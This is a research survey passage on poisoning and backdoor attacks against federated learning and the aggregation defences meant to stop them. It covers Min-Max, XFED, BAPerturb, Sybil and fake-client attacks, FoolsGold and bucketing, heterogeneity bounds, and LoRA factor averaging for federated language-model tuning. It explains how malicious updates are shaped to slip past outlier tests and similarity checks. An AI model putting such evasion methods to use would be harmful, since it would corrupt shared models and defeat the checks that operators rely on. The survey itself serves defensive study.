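| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 12.9 | 45.0 | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 |
| Median | 65.5 | 12.6 | 39.1 | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 |

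Knowing the aggregation rule helped the attacker most against Krum and hardly at all against the median. Min-Max and Min-Sum did more damage to Bulyan than the attack tailored to it. Knowing the honest clients' updates also made little difference, except against Krum. On FEMNIST, an attacker that knew both the rule and the updates reduced Krum's accuracy by 30.0 points, while one that knew neither reduced it by at most 8.0.

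In some cases, the attacker's choice of direction mattered more than either kind of knowledge. On MNIST with Krum, pushing against the honest mean raised the model's accuracy by 4.7 points, while pushing every parameter by the same amount against its expected sign reduced it by 24.1. No direction was best on every dataset. On some tasks, all the attacks did fairly little damage. On MNIST with the median, the largest loss of accuracy was 4.4 points.

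The attacks were weaker when the server drew only 10 of the 50 clients in each round, because some rounds then contained few malicious clients. The accuracy loss from Min-Max on CIFAR-10 fell from 38.7 to 6.5 points under the trimmed mean, and from 34.1 to 15.8 under the median.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also defeated the validation test that Fang and colleagues had proposed, in which the server leaves out one client at a time and measures the change in the model. Their malicious clients send enormous updates. The underlying aggregation rule already removes these, so leaving out any single client changes almost nothing and the test cannot identify which clients to discard. When the underlying rule was the trimmed mean, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 66.8 percent to about the level of guessing.

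### When clients train for longer

In most of these experiments, clients computed a single gradient before reporting to the server. Real clients usually train for longer. In *FedReview*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) had clients go through their data five times per round, with 20 percent of the clients malicious. They found Min-Max ineffective, even under plain averaging, on Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, and EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits.

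Their explanation starts from the direction they used, the reversed honest mean. The malicious update then equals −λ times the honest mean, as in the attack of Xie and colleagues, with λ set by the honest spread. If a fifth of the clients send this update, the plain average is 0.8 − 0.2λ times the honest mean, which reaches zero at λ = 4. On Purchase-100, λ under Min-Max varied between −1 and 2, and at negative values the malicious update points in the same direction as the honest mean. Longer training probably has this effect because the honest updates have more in common, which makes their mean long compared with their spread. For λ to exceed 2, the permitted shift away from the honest mean has to be more than three times as long as the mean itself.

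This result concerns Min-Max and does not show that the aggregation rules are safe. When Zheng and colleagues set λ to 5, above the values Min-Max had computed, accuracy on Purchase-100 fell from 85.5 to 0.4 percent under plain averaging, from 81.7 to 14.3 under Multi-Krum, from 85.3 to 37.6 under the median, and from 84.7 to 52.1 under the trimmed mean. They also tried only one direction, although Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had found others more effective on some datasets.

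### Malicious clients that never communicate

All the attacks so far need the malicious clients to pool information and agree on what to send, which Mouri and colleagues consider unrealistic. In their own attack, XFED, each malicious client works alone. It has its own data and the successive versions of the shared model, but no information about the aggregation rule, the honest clients' updates or the other malicious clients' updates. Mouri and colleagues have in mind malware that spreads through infected apps and then acts on each phone without further instructions.

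A client on its own cannot measure how far honest updates differ from each other. XFED infers a plausible distance from how far the shared model moves between rounds, then shifts the client's own honest update by about that much in a harmful direction. This assumes that large, scattered honest updates also tend to move the shared model further. The estimate is rough, but the attacker only needs a shift that most rules will accept.

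Mouri and colleagues tested XFED on six datasets with 20 percent of clients malicious. The table compares XFED's stronger version with Min-Max, whose malicious clients did share their updates. The entries are again losses in percentage points, but calculated from the average accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, like Baruch and colleagues, used the accuracy in the best round, which makes the damage look smaller.

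| Rule or defence | XFED, MNIST | Min-Max, MNIST | XFED, CIFAR-10 | Min-Max, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.4 | 17.7 | 76.5 | 22.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 9.1 | 21.9 | 20.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 13.6 | 51.2 | 16.0 |
| Median | 12.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 | 67.5 | 28.4 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 7.7 |

On MNIST, an attacker controlling 5 percent of clients could defeat FLAME and four other recent defences. FLAME groups updates by direction, shortens the long ones and adds noise. Only FLTrust, which compares each update with one the server computes on its own trusted data, held up in every test.

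The paper's claim that XFED beats existing attacks in almost all cases overstates its results against the classic aggregation rules. Under median aggregation, Fang et al.'s attack did more damage on both datasets in the table. Still, XFED's malicious clients lost surprisingly little by not coordinating. They also send different updates, so a server looking for duplicates would find none.

Multi-Krum did comparatively well, and Mouri and colleagues recommend it for servers that have no trusted data and expect fewer than 20 percent of clients to be malicious. It may have done well partly because a lone malicious client adds its shift to the random deviation from its own training, which puts its update somewhat further from the honest ones than they are from each other. Coordinated clients can reduce this distance by averaging their deviations away.

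Mouri and colleagues also reject Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion that plain averaging is good enough in practice. The two sides mainly disagree about how many clients an attacker can control. Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed 0.01 to 0.1 percent, while the XFED experiments used 1 to 30 percent. The experiments therefore do not contradict the earlier measurements. But Mouri and colleagues argue that larger shares are easier to reach than they seemed, since the attacker no longer has to keep hundreds of thousands of phones in contact.

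### Updates near the edge of what a defence accepts

Every defence of this kind draws a boundary around the updates it trusts, and either discards updates outside it or gives them less weight. *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi et al., AAAI 2026) introduces BAPerturb, an attack based on this observation. Its malicious updates stay inside the boundary but off-centre, and the attacker uses the server's last update as an estimate of the centre. If the server accepts them, the model moves a little, and the region of trusted updates moves with it in the next round.

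They tested 13 rules and defences in a setting that favours the server, with 1,000 clients for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a random tenth of them taking part in each round. The table gives the final models' error rates in percent, where random guessing would give 90.

| Rule or defence | Min-Max, MNIST | BAPerturb, MNIST | Min-Max, CIFAR-10 | BAPerturb, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 5 | 72 | 52 | 90 |
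| Multi-Krum | 5 | 14 | 90 | 46 |
| Median | 5 | 38 | 11 | 84 |
| Trimmed mean | 5 | 69 | 72 | 90 |
| Geometric median | 4 | 88 | 84 | 90 |
| Bulyan | 4 | 72 | 85 | 90 |
| FLAME | 1 | 2 | 15 | 18 |
| RoseAgg | 1 | 2 | 32 | 20 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that most older attacks fail when the server samples clients. Min-Max did fail on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it reduced the accuracy of the model trained with Multi-Krum to that of random guessing. Clients on CIFAR-10 went through their data five times per round, as in the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, so longer local training does not reliably stop Min-Max either.

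FLAME and RoseAgg, which reduces the weight of suspicious updates, largely withstood BAPerturb. But XFED had cut FLAME's accuracy on MNIST by 79 points, so FLAME's success against one attack did not reliably predict its success against another.

### Why an outlier test must let small deviations through

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) turn this pattern into a general argument about backdoors. They describe an attack by its deviation δ, the expected distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one, and sort defences by the deviations they can handle.

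Outlier tests and robust aggregation work best when δ is large, because a distant update is easy to detect and a cap on each client's influence stops the extra distance from increasing its effect. But honest updates also differ from each other, so the server has to accept some deviation to learn anything. Every such defence therefore has some δ below which a malicious update gets through. A stricter test lowers that threshold but also excludes more honest clients.

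In a removal defence, the server accepts the updates and then repairs the model, for instance by training it a little further on clean data. This can erase a backdoor that changed the model slightly, but removing one that changed it a lot takes so much retraining that the model loses much of what it learned from the clients' updates.

The first half of the argument shows that a small malicious update passes the test, but not that such an update can do harm. The threshold might be so low that any update below it is too small to plant a useful backdoor. Most of the paper is about testing empirically whether this is the case.

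Fenaux and colleagues assume an attacker that knows the aggregation rule and all its settings, and sees every honest update of the round before sending its own. Few real attackers would have this much information. The justification comes from cryptography, where designers assume a very strong opponent because a system that withstands it will also withstand weaker ones. A defence that fails against this attacker might still stop an ordinary one.

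### Defeating the defences with one, two or four clients

Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on 13 defences and tested the attacks on seven. The tests used 20 clients training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, with at most eight malicious clients, the largest number for which Krum's guarantee applies. They did not test two combined defences because one component had already failed on its own, or four recent outlier tests because these resemble the ones they had broken. Their claims about those six defences are plausible but untested.

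| Defence | Fewest malicious clients to defeat it | Backdoor success (%) | Accuracy on normal images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6 | 83.0 |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3 | 78.9 |
| Norm-bounding | 1 | 90.5 | 87.9 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 1 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 99.8 | 83.5 |
| Median-of-means, repeated | 2 | 99.8 | 83.8 |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6 | 82.2 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9 | 76.2 |

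A single malicious client can defeat Krum by moving its backdoored update towards the mean of the honest updates until Krum selects it over every honest one. Krum then applies that update without averaging it with any others.

Norm-bounding shortens any update above a fixed length, so the attacker sends updates of the maximum length. A limit tight enough to stop this would also have prevented the model from learning properly. Shejwalkar and colleagues had found that norm-bounding worked as well as much more elaborate rules, but against untargeted attacks and with much smaller shares of malicious clients than the 5 percent that one in 20 represents.

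In median-of-means, the server divides the clients into random groups, averages each group and takes the median of the group averages for each parameter. A huge update distorts its own group's average, which pushes the median slightly to one side. One malicious client could not plant a backdoor, but with two, the small shifts across millions of parameters added up to a working one. This result fits the theory poorly, since the attack uses very large updates, which median-of-means is supposed to withstand. Fenaux and colleagues reply that such rules limit the effective deviation, but the limited deviation was evidently still large enough to plant the backdoor.

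Multi-Metrics was the most resistant. It scores updates by two kinds of distance and by the angle between them, then averages the best 30 percent, or six of the 20. Since each score depends on all the updates, the attacker can look for updates that score well and make the honest ones score badly. Four malicious clients could then supply two thirds of the averaged updates, even though 80 percent of clients are honest. Multi-Metrics also weights each selected client by the number of examples it claims to have, which the server cannot check.

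FLAME combines several steps that guard against updates with unusual angles or lengths, or against small numbers of attackers. None of them stops several clients that send moderate updates. Two such clients barely defeated it, with 55.6 percent success, while eight reached 98.3 percent.

### Combining an outlier test with a repair step

If outlier tests stop large deviations and repair removes small ones, a server that uses both leaves the attacker only the range in between. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that for some pairs of defences this range is empty. They tested six pairs, each combining a defence from the table with fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images, which is 4 percent of the training data and slightly less than one client holds.

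| Defence combined with fine-tuning | Fewest malicious clients to defeat it | Backdoor success (%) | Accuracy on normal images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | more than 8 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Krum | more than 8 | 26.9 | 76.0 |
| Multi-Metrics | more than 8 | 35.5 | 79.6 |
| Norm-bounding | 4 | 67.9 | 83.5 |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 84.7 | 79.1 |
| Median-of-means, repeated | 2 | 94.3 | 81.2 |

The improvement for Krum is striking because a single client had defeated both Krum and fine-tuning when the server used them separately. The first three pairs also held on MNIST and when clients had heterogeneous data. The server cannot measure whether a backdoor remains, so it has to use accuracy alone to decide when to stop fine-tuning. In every case checked, the best time to stop was when accuracy was highest.

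But three of the six pairs failed, and fine-tuning did not raise the number of clients the attacker needed against median-of-means. "Undefeated" also means only that the backdoor worked less than half the time. With Multi-Metrics it still worked on more than a third of the attacker's images, which few operators of a security system would accept. The successful pairs also produced models five to ten percentage points less accurate than the undefended model, which reached 84.6 percent with eight malicious clients.

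The attacks on the combinations may not have been the strongest possible. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on an outlier test is also the best attack on that test combined with any repair step, since in both cases the attacker wants the largest deviation that passes. They therefore reused the attacks they had built for the outlier tests. But they assume that only the size of the deviation matters. Two updates of the same size can affect the model very differently, and an attacker might find one that passes the test and is hard to remove by fine-tuning.

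The defence also needs clean examples that resemble the clients' data, and many servers do not have any. Fenaux and colleagues suggest public data, volunteers or a trusted client as sources. The conjecture is unproved, and all the evidence for it comes from two datasets of small images.

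## Why an honest majority can be missing or insufficient

Most of the attacks described so far succeed even though most clients are honest. Without an honest majority, the robust rules have no guarantees, and an attacker can remove that majority by registering enough clients of its own, without hijacking any phones. The server may also draw too many malicious clients in some rounds by chance. Even if honest clients are the majority in every round, their data may differ so much that most of their updates don't agree.

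### Fake clients

In a Sybil attack, one attacker joins a system under many identities. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, 2018) gave each of ten honest clients all the MNIST images of one digit. They then added fake clients with images of 1s labelled as 7s. The server used plain averaging.

| Fake clients | 1s recognised as 1 (%) | 1s classified as 7 (%) | Accuracy on other digits (%) |
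|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 90.2 |
| 1 | 60.7 | 35.9 | 89.4 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 96.2 | 88.8 |

Two of the twelve clients were fake, so 83 percent were honest. But only one honest client had any 1s in its data, so the two fake clients outnumbered the one client that could have contradicted them.

In a system that anyone can join, the attacker chooses f. Krum and the trimmed mean need an upper limit on f in advance, and any limit the server picks is then a guess. Fung and colleagues therefore designed FoolsGold, a defence that does not need this number. It turns the proximity assumption around. Honest clients have different data, so their updates should differ, while fakes that work towards the same goal should send similar updates. FoolsGold treats similarity as the warning sign:

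1. The server adds up all the updates each client has sent so far, because single updates are noisy.
2. For each pair of clients, it computes the cosine similarity of these sums. This is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.
3. Each client's weight is 1 minus its highest similarity to any other client.
4. The server rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, then pushes them towards 0 or 1. In the setting that Fung and colleagues tested, weights below about 0.38 become 0 and weights above about 0.62 become 1.

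Two fake clients with a similarity of 0.95 would each start with a weight of 0.05 and end with a weight of 0. An extra step protects honest clients that resemble a fake. If an honest client has a similarity of 0.5 to a fake, and that fake is identical to another fake, the server halves the honest client's similarity score to 0.25.

FoolsGold stopped an attack by 990 fake clients on a system with ten honest ones. Multi-Krum failed in a similar test once more than a third of the clients were fake, even though the server had the exact count. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) also found FoolsGold much more resistant than plain averaging on CIFAR-10.

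The defence did worst against a single malicious client, because no other client sent matching updates. Mouri and colleagues later also found that it performed poorly against few attackers and better against many. Fung and colleagues suggest adding Multi-Krum with f = 1, and this combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five fake clients at the same time.

An attacker that knows about FoolsGold can make its fake clients look different from each other. To send the update a from two fake clients, the attacker picks a noise vector ζ of the same length as a and at right angles to it, then sends a + ζ from one and a − ζ from the other. The two updates have a similarity of 0, but the noise cancels in the sum and the server still receives 2a. Fung and colleagues countered this by comparing only the parameters that matter most to the model's output. The attack failed when FoolsGold compared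 fewer than 10 percent of the parameters. At 1 percent, honest clients began to look alike too, and accuracy fell.

In another attack, the fake clients track how similar their updates are to one another and send poisoned updates only in rounds when that similarity is low. With a strict similarity cutoff, the attacker needed at least ten fake clients for every honest client that opposed it. Fung and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough fake clients can defeat FoolsGold this way. That ratio is hard to reach by hijacking phones but may be easy to reach by creating fake accounts.

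FoolsGold can also penalise honest clients whose data are similar, and Shejwalkar and colleagues cite a study in which it greatly reduced the model's accuracy. It needs access to each client's individual update, so it cannot run under secure aggregation.

### Fake clients without any data

The fakes in that experiment held real images. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, assume an attacker that has no data and knows only the shared model the server sends out. It runs phone emulators, several on one computer, and registers each as a client. It also picks a model w′ with random parameters, whose accuracy is close to guessing. In every round, each fake sends

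λ(w′ − w),

where w is the current shared model and λ is a large number, one million in most of the tests. The fakes thus pull the shared model towards the same useless model throughout training.

Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 genuine clients. Adding ten fake clients made a model trained with plain averaging no better than guessing. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, 100 fake clients reduced accuracy under the trimmed mean by 32 percent, and 250 reduced it by 49 percent. Two simpler attacks, sending large random noise and reversing the last change to the shared model, reduced accuracy by at most 4 percent with 100 fake clients.

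The fake clients' enormous values shift the trimmed mean in the same way as Fang and colleagues' attack. If honest values follow a normal distribution, 100 fake clients among 1,100 shift each parameter by about 0.2σ, less than half the shift in the earlier example with 20 malicious clients out of 100. MPAF probably succeeds because these small shifts always point towards w′ and add up, whereas the simpler attacks change direction from round to round.

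Shortening long updates did not solve the problem either. On Fashion-MNIST, the best accuracy under attack was 68 percent when the server combined this with the trimmed mean, compared with 85 percent without an attack.

The fakes were a minority in all these tests, at most a fifth of the clients, but adding more costs little. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places MPAF at one end of a range of attacks ordered by cost and impact, because it requires the least knowledge and ability. FoolsGold should detect this version of MPAF easily, since all the fakes send the same update, but Cao and Gong did not test that defence. If fakes become the majority, the server cannot tell from the updates alone which group is honest. At best, it can narrow the choice to a short list of models, as in list-decodable learning.

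### Rounds without an honest majority

A rule combines only the updates of one round, so it needs an honest majority among the clients the server has just drawn. Suppose 20 percent of a large pool is malicious and the server draws ten clients at random. The probability of drawing exactly k malicious clients is

C(10, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients out of ten. Adding this up for k from 5 to 10 gives 3.3 percent. About one round in 30 therefore has no honest majority, and the chance of at least one such round in 100 is 96 percent. In that round the attacker can set the median to any value.

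Other rules reach their limits sooner.

| Rule, with ten clients per round | Malicious clients tolerated | Rounds that exceed this (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4 | 3.3 |
| Krum | 3 | 12.1 |
| Trimmed mean, removing two values at each end | 2 | 32.2 |
| Bulyan | 1 | 62.4 |

An attack may still fail in some of these rounds, but the rule's guarantee no longer applies. A server that sets f to the expected number of malicious clients, as in the third row, will often be wrong.

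Drawing more clients makes an honest majority much more likely. With 50 per round, only about two rounds in a million lack one. The trimmed mean still needs a safety margin, because a server that removes the ten highest and ten lowest values will face more than ten malicious clients in about 42 percent of rounds. If clients send only some of their parameters, whether honest clients form a majority can also vary by parameter.

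Later honest rounds can repair some of the damage from a bad one. Cao and Gong object that this does not help when the bad round comes near the end of training.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference to the attacks, except under plain averaging. This does not contradict the calculation for 20 percent malicious clients, because they tested with only 1 percent. At that share, even a round of ten clients lacks an honest majority only about once in 40 million rounds.

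### Honest clients that do not agree

Suppose there are five clients, all honest, and they send 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1 for a parameter. The mean is 0.2, but the median is 1. Krum with f = 1 also returns 1, because each client that sends 1 has two neighbours with the same value and so scores 0, while the other two clients score 4. If the difference comes from the clients' data, it will recur in every round, so the two minority clients will have no influence however long training lasts, and larger batches will not help.

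*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows that median aggregation can fail even when every client is honest. In an experiment on MNIST with 24 honest clients, the images were sorted by digit before being divided among the clients, and each digit was about half as common as the one before. The test images had the same imbalance. Plain averaging reached 98.8 percent accuracy, but the median reached only 80.4 percent. The two most common digits made up about 75 percent of the images and the top three about 87 percent, so the model trained with the median had learned little beyond the most common digits.

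An attacker can shift the median without sending any unusual values. In the mimic attack, every malicious client copies the update of the same honest client. Suppose three honest clients send 1 and two send −1. If two malicious clients copy a client that sends −1, there are four values of −1 and three of 1, so the median falls from 1 to −1 even though five of the seven clients are honest. The plain average moves only from 0.2 to about −0.14.

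Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack with 25 clients, five of them malicious. They also proposed a remedy called bucketing, in which the server randomly divides the updates into buckets of s, averages each bucket and applies its usual aggregation rule to the averages. The table gives accuracy in percent with and without buckets of two. The digits were imbalanced only in the test without an attack.

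| Rule | No attack | No attack, buckets | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Centred clipping starts from a guess of the average, shortens any client's deviation from that guess that exceeds a maximum length, and then moves the guess by the mean of all the deviations. It did well because it does not discard any client, but the server has to choose the maximum length. When clients had similar data, all five rules lost little accuracy under the mimic attack.

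Karimireddy and colleagues say that no server can distinguish the mimics from the honest client they copy. A server could check for duplicates, but it could not tell which client was the original, and excluding all the matching clients would exclude the honest one too.

Bucketing has the same drawback as the batch averages used with the geometric median. Buckets of size s divide the variance by s, but they can also multiply the malicious share by s. In the experiment, five malicious clients in separate buckets would control 5 of 13 averages, or 38 percent. For Krum, the bucketing theorem requires this share to stay below 25 percent. With 20 percent malicious clients, buckets of two already violate this condition, so the theorem does not cover Krum's improvement from 37.3 to 53.2 percent.

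*Fixing by Mixing* adds that random buckets reduce the variation only on average. In some rounds, similar clients end up in the same buckets and the bucket averages differ as much as the original updates did, which gives the attacker the best opportunity.

### How much disagreement a server can tolerate

No aggregation rule can solve this problem completely. Let ζ² be the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean g. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that for any training algorithm, there are honest clients for which the squared length of g at the final model is at least on the order of (f/n)ζ². More rounds or computation cannot reduce this error because, as with the minimum robustness coefficient, the server cannot tell which clients are honest.

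The bound describes the worst case and requires honest clients to disagree even at the best model. A very large model may fit every client's data at once, so that every honest gradient is zero at the best model. For this case, Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the squared disagreement is at most B²‖g‖², so it vanishes with the mean gradient g. They prove that attackers cannot stop g from shrinking to zero if B² is below 1/(60c·f/n), where c is a constant that depends on the rule. This condition is demanding because, with 20 percent malicious clients and c = 1, B² must be below 1/12, so honest gradients may typically differ from their mean by at most 29 percent of its length.

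Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, combine the two assumptions. If gᵢ is the gradient of honest client i over all its data, they require that

average of ‖gᵢ − g‖² ≤ G² + B²‖g‖².

G measures the disagreement that remains when the mean gradient is zero, and B measures how fast the disagreement can grow as the mean gradient gets longer. Under this assumption, no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

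f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

The breakdown point is the usual one half only if B = 0. It falls to a third for B = 1 and a sixth for B = 2.

An example with ten clients shows where the formula comes from. Three clients have data that favour the value 0 for some parameter, three have data that favour 100, and the parameter hardly matters to the other four. Three clients are malicious, and they could be either the group favouring 0 or the group favouring 100. The best value for the seven honest clients is close to 100 in the first case and close to 0 in the second, but the server cannot tell the two cases apart. Whatever value it chooses is off by about 50 or more in one of them, and the error could be far larger because the attacker could have used a million instead of 100.

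In this case, three of the honest gradients have the same value, h, and the other four are near zero. Their mean is 3h/7 and their variance is 12h²/49, which is 4/3 of the squared mean. With B² = 4/3, the formula gives a breakdown point of 3/10, which equals the share of malicious clients. Seven of the ten clients are honest, but four of them have no influence on this parameter, which leaves three honest clients against three malicious ones.

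The proof of Allouah and colleagues covers strongly convex losses. Below the breakdown point, it gives a minimum error proportional to

G² × f/(n − (2 + B²)f),

which agrees with the bound of Karimireddy and colleagues when B = 0 and f/n is well below one half. The formula is a limit for all algorithms, and known rules are not proven to reach it. For a rule with robustness coefficient κ, the guarantee requires κB² < 1. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, the limit allows B² up to 8. The proven coefficient of about 5.1 for the geometric median covers only B² below about 0.2.

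Allouah and colleagues tested Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median on MNIST, after first averaging each update with its nearest neighbours. Ten honest clients each held images of a single digit, and the malicious clients sent updates with reversed signs. Training failed to converge under all four rules once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. This would match the formula if B² were 2. But B is hard to measure, and Allouah and colleagues could only approximate it, so the experiment supports the general claim better than it supports the exact formula.

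### When plain averaging does better

If robust rules lose accuracy by discarding honest clients, the plain average might be the better choice against a weak attack. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves this under two conditions. First, the malicious clients follow the protocol and poison only their labels, which keeps their gradients within some distance A of the honest mean. Second, the honest clients' data are so heterogeneous that the largest distance ξ of an honest gradient from that mean is about as large as A.

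Under these conditions, the part of the error that further training cannot remove is of the order of

- (f/n)²ξ² for the plain average
- (f/n)²ξ² / (1 − 2f/n)² for the trimmed mean
- (f/n)ξ² for centred clipping.

No rule that treats all clients alike can do better than the first of these. The trimmed mean's bound is about 1.6 times the plain average's when 10 percent of clients are malicious, but 25 times when 40 percent are. The theorem for the plain average holds even without an honest majority, although the error is then large.

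The experiments used ten clients, one of which had poisoned labels. When each client held a single class, plain averaging did best on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the trimmed mean failed on neural networks. When clients had similar data, plain averaging was clearly the worst for a linear classifier on MNIST. Plain averaging's advantage therefore depends on strong heterogeneity, as the theory predicts.

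It also concerns overall accuracy. Fung and colleagues divided MNIST the same way, with one digit per client, and found that two clients with false labels made a plainly averaged model misread nearly every 1. Overall accuracy reflects little of this damage, because only about a tenth of the test images are 1s. An attacker that controls its client's software can also still send the −54 from the first example, which breaks the first condition.

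### How many clients an attacker can control

All these problems become less serious if attackers control very few clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for attackers to control 0.1 percent of clients when poisoning data and 0.01 percent when poisoning updates, largely because of cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break into them. For an app with a billion users, 0.01 percent is 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million, while the 25 percent assumed in many papers would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would also have to avoid malware scanners and update its code whenever the app changed. Someone with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's maker might control more clients, but would probably control the server too.

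At the share realistic for each attack, poisoned data reduced accuracy under plain averaging from 86.6 to 85.1 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4 to 85.3 percent on Purchase, while poisoned updates reduced it to 82.9 and 76.4 percent. The paper is inconsistent on FEMNIST, where the loss from poisoned updates is ten percentage points in the introduction but about two in the results section. A ten-point loss would be serious, as is the nine-point loss on Purchase.

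The case for simple defences is stronger. Norm-bounding protected the model about as well as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and it takes about as little computation as plain averaging. A production system may draw 5,000 clients per round, and Krum would then have to compute about 12.5 million distances between their updates. In a test over 5,000 rounds with 0.1 percent of clients sending poisoned updates, the model lost less than 5 percent accuracy under norm-bounding and none under the other two rules. Limiting the number of examples each client may contribute was already effective against poisoned data.

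In MPAF, Cao and Gong reply directly to this argument. They accept that hijacking phones is expensive but argue that emulating them is cheap. In their tests, the attack worked about as well when the server drew 1 percent of the clients as when it drew all of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed that there would be no Sybil attacks. In their view, a company that cannot keep out millions of fake accounts should fix its device checks before it uses federated learning. The disagreement is therefore about how many emulated phones would pass such checks, which neither paper measures. The low shares of malicious clients seem plausible for an app that verifies its devices well, but a system that accepts any client lacks this protection.

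*Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) considers a malicious share of up to 5 percent realistic for poisoned data and 1 percent for poisoned updates, which are 50 and 100 times the previous figures. *BadSampler* (2024) accepts the criticism of earlier experiments and designs its attack for the production settings that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe. Mouri and colleagues simulated 10,000 clients, with the server sampling 1 percent per round, and found that XFED did more damage as the malicious share rose from 1 to 30 percent.

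### Small consortia

The argument from cost does not apply to a group of ten hospitals or banks, where the attacker needs to control only one member. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider poisoned updates so unlikely in such groups, because of contracts and professional maintenance, that they tested only poisoned data from the members' customers or patients. With 50 members, such data had no effect even under plain averaging.

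That test does not cover a member that is itself dishonest. Their own introduction says that federated learning is attractive because it lets parties that do not trust each other, such as competing banks, work together. Contracts make an attack riskier for a competitor, but they do not remove the motive.

Researchers who design systems for such groups disagree about the threat. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* treats the members as trusted organisations and rules out poisoned updates. *PPFPL* (2025) cites the good reputation of large organisations to justify a weaker assumption, that fewer than half of them are malicious. *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) expects that a bank may send random noise or a backdoor. It divides the banks into groups and requires what it calls an honest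 majority in each, but defines this as fewer than m − 1 malicious members out of m, which would allow eight in a group of ten.

In small groups, the members know each other, so fake identities are much less of a problem, and everyone takes part in every round, so the majority does not depend on chance. But disagreement between honest members is harder to avoid, because a children's hospital and a cancer clinic have different patients. By the formula of Allouah and colleagues, a group of ten can tolerate one malicious member only if B² is below 8, two only if B² is below 3, and three only if B² is below 4/3.

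## Low-rank updates: when the factors are checked and not their product

Organisations that adapt a large language model together rarely exchange full updates, because each client would have to send billions of numbers every round. Instead, each client usually sends pairs of thin matrices, and the product of each pair is added to the model's weights. If the server tests and averages the thin matrices separately, an attacker can send two that look ordinary individually but have a harmful product.

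### Structured updates and LoRA

A structured update is one that the client restricts to a special form before training. Konečný, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Federated Learning*, introduced the idea to save upload time, since the average American connection then downloaded at 55.0 megabits per second but uploaded at only 18.9. They tried low-rank updates and sparse updates, in which most entries are zero.

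A low-rank update is the product of two thin matrices, called its factors. If a layer of the model has a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a full update to it has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank, written r, of 16, the factors are a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix. Their product has the same shape as the full update, but the two factors together have only 131,072 entries, 128 times fewer.

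In Konečný and colleagues' preferred version, each client draws one factor at random every round and trains only the other. This makes honest updates hard to compare. *Safety Anchor* (2026), a paper on harmful fine-tuning outside federated learning, proves that two rank-1 updates built on independent random vectors are almost certainly nearly perpendicular, regardless of training. With 4,096 entries per vector, the cosine of the angle between the updates is typically 0.016 or less.

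Distance-based rules work badly when honest updates point in very different directions. If nine honest updates have the same length L and are all at right angles to each other, the squared distance between any two is 2L². If a tenth client sends only zeros, its update is at a squared distance of L² from each of them. Krum would select the zeros, and the model would not change.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains both factors, A and B. The client keeps the original weights W fixed and uses W + AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows. A turns the layer's inputs into r numbers, and B turns those into outputs. (Many papers write the product as BA, with A still on the input side.) Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so AB is zero and the model is unchanged at first.

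*ProtegoFed* (2026) describes LoRA as the mainstream method for federated instruction tuning, in which clients train a language model on examples of instructions and good answers. The server and clients exchange only the factors A and B for each adapted layer, and the server averages the clients' versions.

### Why servers average the factors separately

The server could average the products instead, but the average of ten products of rank 16 can have a rank of 160, which would not fit into factors of the same size. *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (He, Chen and Feng, 2026) describes methods that solve this by stacking. The server places the clients' A matrices side by side and their B matrices on top of one another, and the product of the stacked matrices is exactly the weighted average of the clients' products. With ten clients, however, the server has to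 send back ten times as many numbers.

Averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately keeps both factors small and works with ordinary averaging software. FedIT does this, and many later systems have copied it.

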